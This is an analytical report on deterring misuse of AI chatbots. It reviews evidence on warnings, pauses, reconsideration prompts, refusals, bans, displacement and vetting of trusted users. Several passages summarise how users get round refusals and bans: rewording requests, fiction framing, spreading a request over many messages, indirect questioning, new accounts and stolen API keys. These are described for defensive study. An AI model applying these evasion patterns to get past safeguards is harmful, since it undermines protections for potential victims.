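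A banner can also change what intruders do once inside a system. *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) found that a surveillance message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. The researchers call this "modest support" for restrictive deterrence. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises a later randomised experiment on 300 internet addresses at an American university, in which banners affected how intruders moved around the system and changed file permissions.

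A shorter intrusion is not necessarily less harmful. An intruder who leaves after two minutes may have already copied everything worth taking, or may have left because the warning made them suspect the computer was a trap. The experiments also did not track whether intruders moved on to other targets. The state-backed group in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case would presumably have treated such a banner as useful information about the victim's security.

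### ChatGPT's warning and 24-hour pause

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI introduced a deterrence warning in ChatGPT, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* along with its new image classifier. ChatGPT already blocked requests for material that sexualises children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) sets out what now happens as well:

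1. A warning interrupts the user, explains the consequences and says where to get help.
2. OpenAI removes the conversation.
3. It pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours but keeps specialist support available.
4. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

OpenAI consulted the Lucy Faithfull Foundation (the charity behind Stop It Now) and Joel Scanlan, who worked on both the decoy experiments and the Pornhub evaluation. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) says that Scanlan independently evaluated "a trial of the deterrent messages". That trial may well be the Pornhub one, so the article isn't good evidence that anyone has tested the warnings in ChatGPT.

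The earlier studies support some parts of the measure much better than others.

| Part of the measure | Nearest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about consequences | Turned back about a third of would-be visitors in the 2022 decoy trial | Whether it adds anything to a refusal |
| Route to specialist help | Messages about help reduced clicks, but few Pornhub users asked for help | Whether ChatGPT users are more willing to ask |
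| Removal of the conversation | None of the trials included this | Whether it stops people from continuing the attempt |
| 24-hour pause | None of the trials included this | Whether people give up, wait or use another service |
| Longer restrictions for repeated violations | Some Pornhub users ignored repeated warnings | Whether a stronger penalty stops them |

The pause could be the most useful part. It immediately penalizes the user, particularly someone who relies on ChatGPT for work, and prevents them from rewording the request right away. A tempted user may also lose interest overnight. Users who stay on one account can trigger the warning only about once a day, so they should get used to it more slowly than users did on Pornhub.

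A pause has less effect on someone who has a second account. Like the pauses for violent talk, it may also alert a determined user, who can then disguise the next request. A quiet refusal reveals less, but it doesn't deter anyone.

Some users spend a long time leading a model towards something it would normally refuse. Removing the conversation forces them to start again, which may be why OpenAI does it. But users may also think the evidence has been deleted, which would weaken the warning. If OpenAI keeps a copy for a possible report, saying so in the message would probably deter more people.

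Pausing someone's access by mistake does more harm than showing them a warning by mistake. A survivor describing abuse, or a frightened parent, may use many of the same words as an offender. Losing access for a day after such a disclosure could feel like a punishment for asking for help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to disclosures of abuse, but it helps only if the system correctly identifies a disclosure. OpenAI could report how many pauses it reverses after an appeal, though this would miss some mistakes because some people who have just disclosed abuse will not want to appeal.

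OpenAI appears to have published no results by early December, less than three weeks after the announcement. A count of warnings would not be much use without figures for how many people tried again after the pause, and how many of the others were still using ChatGPT.

### From a search box to a conversation

A chatbot has some advantages over a search engine as a place to warn people. Many chatbot users have signed in, so a warning that someone could identify them is easier to believe than it would be on an anonymous pornography site. Pornhub's warning depended on a list of banned terms, whereas an AI system can also judge what a request means. It could therefore recognise an illegal request that contains no banned term, and avoid warning a teacher who asks how to protect children from abuse.

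However, users have more ways to get around a warning in a conversation than in a search box. Besides trying other words, they can claim to be writing a novel or spread the request over twenty innocent-looking messages. A fall in the number of warnings could then mean that users had given up, or that they had become better at disguising what they wanted. To tell which, OpenAI would need to check later conversations for the same aim, not just similar wording.

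People can also argue with the warning. About a fifth of those who used the Pornhub chatbot typed messages instead of pressing buttons. In Scanlan and colleagues' sample, some swore at it or insisted that they had done nothing wrong, and one asked why he liked young girls. The chatbot handled about half of these typed conversations badly. A modern model could answer that last question with some care and connect the person to a human counsellor, which the evaluators wanted future versions to do. Longer conversations also give manipulative people more chances to manipulate the model, so it makes sense for OpenAI to close the original conversation and keep only the support open.

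The decoy trials warned people after a single click, when they had put in almost no time or effort. A ChatGPT user may reach an illegal request after an hour of gradually more extreme fiction. That user is somewhat like an intruder already inside a computer, and the banner experiments suggest that a warning at that stage is more likely to shorten the activity than to end it. An earlier warning might work better, but it would also reach many more people who were only writing fiction.

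A more basic difference is that ChatGPT refuses the request whether or not it shows a warning. In the decoy trials, the warning was the only thing between the user and the site, so a person who turned back had decided not to continue. In ChatGPT, a successful refusal has already stopped the user from getting the material there. The warning can prevent further harm only by affecting what the user does next, which means reducing displacement (s in the formula), and none of the website trials measured displacement.

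OpenAI could test part of this quite easily. It could randomly assign users who make clearly illegal requests to receive a refusal alone, a refusal with a warning, or a refusal with a warning and a pause, then compare how often each group tried again in any wording. The experiment would not give anyone illegal material, and OpenAI could still report the most serious cases from all three groups. Measuring what people did on other services would be much harder and would need cooperation between companies. OpenAI has begun to take part in Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, and this might eventually make some of that measurement possible.

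The results may not extend to other kinds of misuse. A teenager who asks a chatbot to knock a rival offline is much like the people the National Crime Agency tried to reach, and may not know that doing so is a crime. The man with forty false invoices knows that fraud is illegal. A warning might still unsettle him if he believed somebody would read his conversation, but he has no obvious helpline to call, and no trial has tested a warning on anyone like him.

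## Prompts that ask ordinary users to reconsider

Some people misuse AI on impulse, unlike a man who prepares forty false invoices and has had time to think about what he is doing. Suppose a woman has just quarrelled with her neighbour and asks a chatbot to write a post that will humiliate him in front of the whole street. She means to hurt him, but the post may be legal, so there may be no penalty for a deterrence warning to mention. A reconsideration prompt could ask whether she really wants to post it, while leaving her free to do so.

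A prompt to reconsider can only work if people sometimes make harmful choices that they would not make after a pause. There are good reasons to think they do. People in a hurry may not have thought about the victim. Angry people probably have, but may feel differently an hour later. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) cites earlier research in which Facebook users regretted posts they had written in a highly emotional state. Self-deception may also play a part. According to one influential psychological theory, people cheat when they benefit from it, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. A timely reminder of their own standards should then make the cheating harder to excuse.

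None of this applies to someone who has calmly decided to do harm, and who can dismiss the prompt with one click. The prompt's big practical advantage is that it barely inconveniences innocent users who see it by mistake. A company can therefore show it on much weaker evidence than it would need to ban a user, and can also use it for cruel but legal requests that it does not want to forbid.

### Twitter's experiment

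The best test of such a prompt ran on Twitter for six weeks in early 2021. The researchers, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, all worked for Twitter, which paid for the research. An algorithm scored English-language replies to other users for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The first time someone tried to post a reply that scored above a threshold, Twitter randomly assigned them either to see prompts from then on or never to see one. The experiment enrolled 219,052 people, about half in each group.

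The prompt displayed the draft reply and asked whether the user wanted to review it before posting. Three buttons let the user post, edit or delete the reply. Nobody saw more than two prompts in a day.

The algorithm flagged few replies by mistake. Before the experiment, five people read each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered a prompt, and in 95 per cent of cases most of the five judged the reply toxic. Precision was probably this high because insults are common and easy to see in the text. Reviewers of flagged AI conversations can seldom expect the same.

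People posted 69 per cent of the prompted replies unchanged. They revised 22 per cent and cancelled 9 per cent.

The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the original drafts and found that 37 had become less offensive, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were worse. In 23 cases the user had changed nothing of substance, and in another 18 they had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. If these 100 were typical, the prompt led users to soften about 8 per cent of all prompted replies, and to soften or cancel about 17 per cent.

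People who often wrote offensive replies were no harder to influence at first. Those who went on to trigger five or more prompts cancelled 11 per cent of their replies at the first prompt, the same share as people who only ever triggered one. But as the prompts repeated, people became more likely to post their replies unchanged, which the researchers attribute partly to the novelty wearing off.

The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote later. In the group that saw them, 4.3 per cent fewer people wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9 per cent fewer wrote a fifth. (Katsaros and colleagues give 20 per cent for the fifth in their discussion, but their counts support the lower figure.) People may have become more careful, or cancelling one insult may have ended a quarrel that would have produced several more. Replies to prompted users' posts were also slightly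 less likely to be offensive (2.9 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent in the other group).

The researchers had expected people who saw prompts to delete fewer posts afterwards, because they would have fewer to regret. Deletions did not change, but this is only weak evidence against the theory about hot states. The prompts prevented only about 0.4 offensive replies per person, while people deleted about 18 posts each for all sorts of reasons. The margin of error on deletions was larger than 0.4, so the experiment could hardly have detected the expected drop.

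### How a visible change becomes a small one

People changed or cancelled 31 per cent of the replies that triggered a prompt, but the number of offensive replies per person fell by only 6.4 per cent, from 6.20 to 5.80. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of what accounts for the difference.

| | Replies per person |
|---|---|
| Offensive replies posted by people who saw no prompts | 6.20 |
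| Replies that triggered a prompt in the other group | 1.94 |
| Of these, cancelled (9%) | 0.17 |
| Of these, revised until most readers found them inoffensive (about 7%) | 0.15 |
| Further qualifying replies that people did not write at all | 0.12 |
| Expected fall | 0.44 |
| Measured fall | 0.40 |

Most of the effect disappeared because the prompts appeared on only about a third of the offensive replies (r in the formula), partly due to the limit of two a day. Most of the remaining loss came from people who pressed "post" anyway and from revisions that made no real difference.

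The reconstruction fits the measured result fairly well, but both depend on what counts as offensive, and Twitter counted offensive replies with the same algorithm that triggered the prompts. If people learned to write insults that the algorithm missed, the true fall was smaller than 6.4 per cent. The asterisks suggest that some people were trying to do this. As in the decoy website trials, the comparison group saw no extra screen, so the interruption alone may explain part of the effect.

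The prompts did not significantly change the total number of replies, which matters to Twitter because it makes money from activity. Cutting insults by 6 per cent with almost no downside is well worth doing, but the same reduction in attempts at serious fraud would be a poor safeguard. Even 6 per cent would be optimistic, because fraudsters are less likely than angry people to change their minds.

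### Asking people to think about accuracy

Researchers have tested a gentler prompt on people who share false news. It reminds them that accuracy matters but doesn't question any particular post, so they have to apply the reminder themselves.

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) first asked why people share false stories. They showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and a second group said whether they would consider sharing it. Among Republicans, only 16 per cent of the first group believed a false headline about police arresting hundreds of migrants with suicide vests, but 51 per cent of the second group would have considered sharing it. Yet most participants said it was important to share only accurate news.

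In a later experiment with 710 people, one group had to judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. By comparing them with people who had not been asked, the researchers estimated why people share false headlines:

- Inattention accounted for 51 per cent. People stopped wanting to share these headlines once they had considered whether they were true.
- Mistaken belief accounted for 33 per cent.
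- The remaining 16 per cent was deliberate, since people judged the headline false and would have shared it anyway.

Only the deliberate sharing resembles misuse, and the prompt by definition had no effect on it. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains that drawing attention to accuracy should make little difference to people who knowingly share falsehoods, because they already realise that the content is inaccurate. The success of accuracy prompts is therefore mostly evidence about careless people, many of whom intend no harm.

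A platform would not want to ask users about the accuracy of every headline, so most of the research has used a single reminder to consider accuracy. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 relevant experiments that their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The reminders cut people's stated willingness to share false headlines by 10 per cent and had no significant effect on their willingness to share true ones. Including every experiment, successful or not, protects against selective reporting. But the participants were answering a survey and did not share anything.

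In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, an independent team, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), repeated one of the group's experiments on COVID-19 headlines and found no effect among the first 701 people. They then added 882 more, as their plan required, and found an effect about half the size of the original. Their statistical test did not correct for looking at the data twice, so even that result is a little weaker than it seems.

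Tests on real platforms have found even smaller effects. Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to two untrustworthy news sites, asking each to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources they shared rose by 2 to 5 per cent, depending on whether the researchers counted days without posts. The improvement came from posts that people shared with a click, with no significant improvement in posts to which they added their own words. Typing a harmful request to a chatbot also takes some effort, so the effect of accuracy prompts on one-click sharing may not carry over.

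The largest test, on 33 million Facebook users, replaced a few of their usual adverts with reminders about accuracy. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports the results for people who had shared misinformation in the previous week. In the hour after the first reminder, 2.6 per cent fewer of them shared misinformation. This amounts to about 6 fewer people in every 10,000, because few people share misinformation in any given hour. Over the full three weeks, during which people received about three reminders each, the researchers could not detect an effect.

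A separate Twitter experiment used about three adverts a day for at least eight days. Active users who had previously shared low-quality content became 3.7 to 6.3 per cent less likely to share it. Frequent reminders may keep the effect going, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure that frequency was the reason.

People can scroll past an advert without reading it, so these experiments probably underestimate the effect a prompt in the middle of the screen could have. But the American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes the replications as mixed, and cites a study in which accuracy prompts had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters.

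### Moral reminders that did not hold up

If a reminder about accuracy can improve what people share, a reminder about honesty might reduce cheating. The evidence that it does looked excellent for about a decade.

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published an experiment in which 229 people looked for pairs of numbers that added up to 10. Two participants, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every puzzle they reported solving. Some participants kept their answer sheets, so they could exaggerate without anyone finding out. Before starting, each participant tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school.

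People who could not cheat solved about 3.1 puzzles on average, whether they had recalled books or the Ten Commandments. Among people who could cheat, those who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Recalling the Commandments therefore seemed to eliminate cheating.

Twenty-five laboratories later repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, using a procedure the original researchers had approved. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) found no benefit. In the main analysis of 19 laboratories, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, with a 95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. A reduction anywhere near the original 1.45 is very unlikely. In 2024 the journal that published the 2008 paper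 attached an expression of concern about whether its results could be replicated, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

A simpler idea, having people sign a form before they fill it in, fared even worse. Forms usually ask people to sign at the bottom that they have told the truth, after they have already written any lies. A 2012 paper by five researchers, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top. It described two small laboratory experiments and a study of 13,488 car insurance customers, in which those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 per cent further than those who signed at the bottom. Governments around the world tried to put the idea into practice.

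The five researchers and two others later published six new studies with 5,794 people in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They found that moving the signature made no difference, even when they repeated one of the original experiments on 1,235 people. They also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance study already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which should not have happened if the company had assigned thousands of customers at random.

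*Clusterfake*, by Data Colada, a group that investigates suspicious research, states that the insurance study contained fabricated data, a worse problem than a failed randomisation. The investigators do not know for certain who fabricated the data. *Clusterfake* also raises problems with one of the laboratory experiments. The journal has retracted the paper.

Despite these failures, some appeals to honesty do work. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* reports a much larger test of 21 honesty oaths, in which 21,506 people in the UK and the US played an online game where they could evade tax for real money. Compared with no oath, ten of the oaths increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Neither experts nor members of the public could predict which would work best. But *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*,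 based on seven studies, found that oaths had only a small effect.

Some oaths work when the Ten Commandments did not, possibly because an oath makes people promise something about what they are about to do, whereas people reading a list of commandments have to connect it to the task themselves. A notice at the top of a chatbot's screen asking people to use it responsibly seems closer to the list. A company that wants to try an oath should test several wordings on its own users, because even experts are bad at guessing which will work.

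### What makes people stop and think

Designers of a reconsideration prompt have to decide whether to make the user wait, answer a question or do something else before continuing. The most direct comparison comes from research on people who accept bad advice from AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

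Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think for themselves. Depending on the design, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or click a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it to the wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the designs that made them think. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a forced delay to a question. Even with these designs, people found the right ingredient for those meals only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI.

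The experiment measured errors, not wrongdoing. The participants all wanted the right answer, so thinking harder helped them get it. A 30-second wait might calm the woman who is angry with her neighbour, or it might give her time to think of something crueller to say.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the thinking designs helped most among people who enjoy mental effort. Similarly, Pennycook and Rand found that accuracy prompts had larger effects on people who were more reflective and attentive. If the same is true of misuse, reconsideration prompts will do the least for impulsive people, the group they are mainly meant to help.

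Giving people an easy alternative looks promising. On Twitter, more people edited their replies than cancelled them, and milder edits accounted for nearly half of the improvement. Some of those people might have cancelled if they couldn't edit, but others would surely have posted the original. A chatbot could make the alternative even easier by offering the user a firm but civil message about the dispute, instead of leaving them to rewrite the insult.

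Reminding people of the victim might also help. A prompt could name the neighbour and ask how he would feel if his children read the post. None of the experiments described above tested this. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because in the 2021 decoy website trial a message about the performers' distress worked less well than messages about the police. That result may not apply here, since the performers were strangers and the woman will meet her neighbour again. But naming him could make her angrier.

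The timing of a prompt probably matters, although the signature studies show that moving a message a few lines up a form is not enough. Twitter's prompt appeared when people were about to post, and Facebook's reminders had a detectable effect only in the first hour. Both fit the idea that prompts should come just before people act, but neither experiment compared early prompts with late ones.

Repeating a prompt could strengthen or weaken its effect. Twitter's prompt lost some of its effect as people saw it again, much as users learn to click through approval prompts. But in Pennycook and Rand's experiments, combining an accuracy question with further reminders roughly doubled the reduction in people's willingness to share false headlines. The later Twitter adverts used 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. It seems sensible to vary the wording and to save the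 prompt for requests that are probably harmful, but we don't know how long even a varied prompt would keep working.

### Reconsideration inside a chatbot

A chatbot can explain why a particular request is harmful, unlike a standard message on Twitter, which could not give reasons specific to each reply. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that would break the laws of war, and assessed how often the models refused and how clearly they explained why. Most models refused most requests, and a standard safety instruction improved the explanations in most models.

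Mavi and colleagues argue that explained refusals help to prevent misuse, but their study had no human users and did not measure misuse. An explanation may persuade a careless user, such as the landlord compiling details about his tenants, that the request would hurt someone. But a determined user may also learn from it what to leave out of the next request.

Some indirect evidence comes from social media. Katsaros and colleagues cite a study of Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Those who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed. This is encouraging, but users who learned to disguise their posts or moved to another site would also have had fewer posts removed.

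A chatbot could instead ask users to state their purpose before it answers. This might help, since in Köbis's experiments people who had to spell out a dishonest instruction cheated less than those who could set a vague goal. A landlord who has to type why he wants his tenants' bank statements may realise that he has no good reason. A fraudster will lie, and the innocent explanation may make the chatbot more willing to help. The company could reduce that risk by not treating the answer as evidence of good intentions. The answer might still be useful to a reviewer if the rest of the conversation contradicts it.

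Companies may hesitate to interrupt their users. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break, according to the New York Times. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected. That proposal concerned users' wellbeing rather than misuse, but a prompt that asks people to stop what they are doing is likely to face similar resistance. Twitter's finding that people kept replying as much as before may help those who argue for such a prompt.

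The case for a prompt is stronger when an AI agent can act for the user. When a chatbot only writes the humiliating post, the woman still has to copy it, open the residents' page and paste it in, which gives her a moment to change her mind. An agent that can post for her removes that pause. A prompt just before posting would restore it and could show her the exact words and who would read them. It would have to look different from the agent's routine approval prompts, or she would probably click through it out of habit.

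The effect would also be easier to measure with an agent, because the company could see whether the agent had published the post. With an ordinary chatbot, the company would know only that she had dropped the request. She might have calmed down or written the post herself.

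## What users do after they are stopped

Anyone stopped by a refusal, a reviewer or a supplier can give up, reword the request, open a new account, use another company's model, run an open model (one that anyone can download) or do the job without AI. The company that stopped them sees little beyond the rewording and some of the new accounts, so s, the share of stopped users who succeed by another route, is the hardest of the four factors to measure.

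### Giving up or trying again

The best evidence on what follows a refusal comes from public logs of real conversations. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse one person's request and answer an almost identical one from someone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment on 15 models, comparing how often people sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

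In 7 of the 13 samples that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal cut the share of people who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. Kireyev's figures imply that the number who continued in those seven fell by a quarter to a half. In the other six, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most users who wrote again after a refusal kept trying. Of their messages, 58 per cent repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20 per cent used tricks or pressure to get round the refusal. When the AI had answered the request, only 6.5 per cent of follow-up messages used tricks or pressure. In one sample, a few persistent users retried so often that refusals seemed to increase the number of people who continued, and a spot check found that retrying often worked.

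A company that only counts how many people leave after a refusal will overestimate the refusal's effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests.

The logs come from research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the models date from 2023 to 2025. Many of the requests were only mildly risky, so most of these people were probably not trying to harm anyone. The logs also end when the user leaves, so they don't show whether that person gave up or opened another chatbot. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of refusals in conversations about mental health, some people came to accept the refusal, while one moved from ChatGPT to Gemini.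 None of them was misusing AI, but switching was evidently easy.

### New accounts and stolen access

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals, equal to about 3.5 per cent of the number of bans, and overturned 42,000 bans. It does not say how many banned users came back. The low appeal rate could mean that many accounts were disposable, or that people lost interest or went elsewhere. A company can miss a returning user even when it is looking for them, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

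Published investigations show that some people try hard to return. Propaganda operators rotated accounts and disguised their locations, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which users got round regional blocks and hid the purpose of their biological research. The National (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it is still banning accounts in one such group as it finds them.

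Other attackers used somebody else's accounts. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Banning the owner would punish the victim of the theft, and a reviewer would find the attacker's messages mixed with legitimate ones. A different group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

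Stolen Claude keys give attackers free computing power and somebody else's name to hide behind, as Anthropic points out. Criminals would therefore have reason to steal them even if an open model did the job equally well, so the thefts don't show that open models aren't good enough.

Some users settle for less than they asked for. A Russian-speaking operator who was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he switched to claims from anonymous sources. The propaganda went on, but the refusal may have spared the people he wanted to name. The formula counts a workflow as either harmful or not, so it doesn't measure this kind of improvement.

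These are striking cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish, so we can't use them to estimate what share of banned users open new accounts. No company appears to have published that figure, or any estimate of how many stopped users turn to a competitor, an open model or ordinary methods.

### What a blocked user can get elsewhere

A stopped user who looks for another route has to find one that works. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that web searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. Refusing such a task earns a model a good score on the test but does little to hinder the user.

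The paper therefore measures "misuse uplift", the extra help an attacker gets from a strong, guarded model:

**Uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model − share completed with a weak, unguarded one**

Suppose attackers can complete 60 of 100 harmful tasks with a company's model and 45 of those 60 with a free one. If everyone the company stops tries the free model, s is 45 ÷ 60, or 75 per cent. Even a checkpoint that stops every attacker then prevents only 15 of the 60 tasks.

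Existing tests could not measure uplift well, so Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate biology questions. They kept the 50 that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused and strong models without safeguards could answer. Refusals did not reliably block the answers to these questions, where a checkpoint should matter most. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1 per cent of them when asked directly, and about half when the researchers approached them indirectly. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

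The result also depends heavily on which free model the attacker has. The researchers mainly compared against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. To decide which answers were correct, they kept only questions on which three stronger models agreed, and two of those, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are also open. An attacker who could run these larger models might not have needed a closed one, even for the "hard" questions.

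Open models have improved since then, but the best are still some months behind the best closed ones, which leaves a gap in the most dangerous areas. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If Anthropic is right, a checkpoint on Fable 5 prevents some misuse that a checkpoint on an older model does not. But its value falls once an open model catches up, because nobody can take back a downloaded model. The delay is useful mainly if other people use it to improve defences, for example by extending DNA screening.

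The gap between the best models and weaker ones hardly matters for everyday fraud. People don't need the best model to write a forty-line false invoice, and they forged documents for centuries without AI.

### Does blocked crime simply move?

Preventing a crime in one place sometimes moves it to another, though less often than critics of prevention have long claimed. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier, which allowed 574 observations of what happened beyond the measures' targets. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations. A "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls where nobody took any measures, appeared in 27 per cent. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime, as the Center for Problem-Oriented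 Policing explains in its advice to police.

The 26 per cent is a share of observations, not offenders, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of thwarted burglars rob somebody else, and we can't use it as s in the formula. Researchers can also miss displacement if offenders move further away than the study was designed to detect, or switch to a crime it wasn't designed to detect.

Later work supports the general finding. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) concluded that when police concentrated on small areas, displacement was "far from inevitable" and a spread of benefits to nearby areas seemed more likely.

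The reasons offenders give up when they are blocked may not apply to software. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), explains that much crime depends on places that make it easy, such as an industrial estate that is deserted after closing time. If the owners install fences, good locks and lights, many offenders are expected to give up because they have lost an easy target. A blocked AI user can paste the same request into another chatbot in seconds, without travelling to an unfamiliar neighbourhood, and the second chatbot may be just as capable.

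However, people who can easily switch to another service do not always do so. After the FBI closed several booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks) in 2018, attacks stayed down for weeks, even though customers could have moved to a surviving site with a few clicks. Perhaps some were frightened, or couldn't be bothered to find another seller they trusted. But the FBI closed several sellers at once, whereas a user banned by one AI company can still go to any of its competitors.

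The criminological evidence therefore probably applies best to tempted users, who may drop a request if the first attempt is awkward. They may also assume that other companies are watching, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The evidence is a poor guide to determined users, especially those who can run an open model. AI companies could test this by comparing records. If one tightened its safeguards against a particular fraud, the others could check whether requests for help with that fraud rose over the following week.

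### Checking people before they get access

A company that can't stop banned users from returning can decide who may use the most dangerous capabilities before it gives anyone access to them. This could also help with monitoring. Brown and colleagues found that a monitor was better at spotting harmful projects when it was given the most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, which is possible only if the company knows which messages come from the same person.

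In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic expanded programmes that relax safeguards for approved users. In October Anthropic divided its scheme for computer security work into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Main evidence required | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking weaknesses | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Two days |
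| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Background checks, plus proof of expertise such as professional certificates or accreditation | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and work that the tier below does not allow | None |

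Anthropic makes the decisions, and reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in all three tiers. Approved users must generally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can monitor misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI launched its equivalent in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. An automated passport check can make a human checkpoint more effective by tying a later ban to a real person, but it is not a human checkpoint itself. The programme, now called Daybreak, requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to use an approved person's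 account. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research mostly to institutions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also have controls against dishonest insiders and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These conditions matter because a respectable university can employ someone who wants to make a weapon, and OpenAI has vetted the university more closely than the employee. A separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

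### Mistakes and costs of vetting

Vetting can wrongly admit people as well as wrongly refuse them. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. It apologised, but didn't disclose in its guidance how many people lost access or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been refused. Applicants who fail verification may not learn why, because OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a decision. Staff can't overrule the decision either.

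Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This is fair to an honest applicant who sent the wrong document, but also gives a dishonest one another chance. Neither company's guidance includes the number of applicants the company rejects, or the number it approved and later caught misusing the access. Without those figures, we can't tell how well the vetting separates honest applicants from dishonest ones.

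Anthropic reports that some criminal groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access schemes and through companies that test or resell AI. Its September report describes only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos, its most heavily guarded models, in which someone illicitly copied a model's abilities. That is encouraging, but other misuse of those models could have escaped detection.

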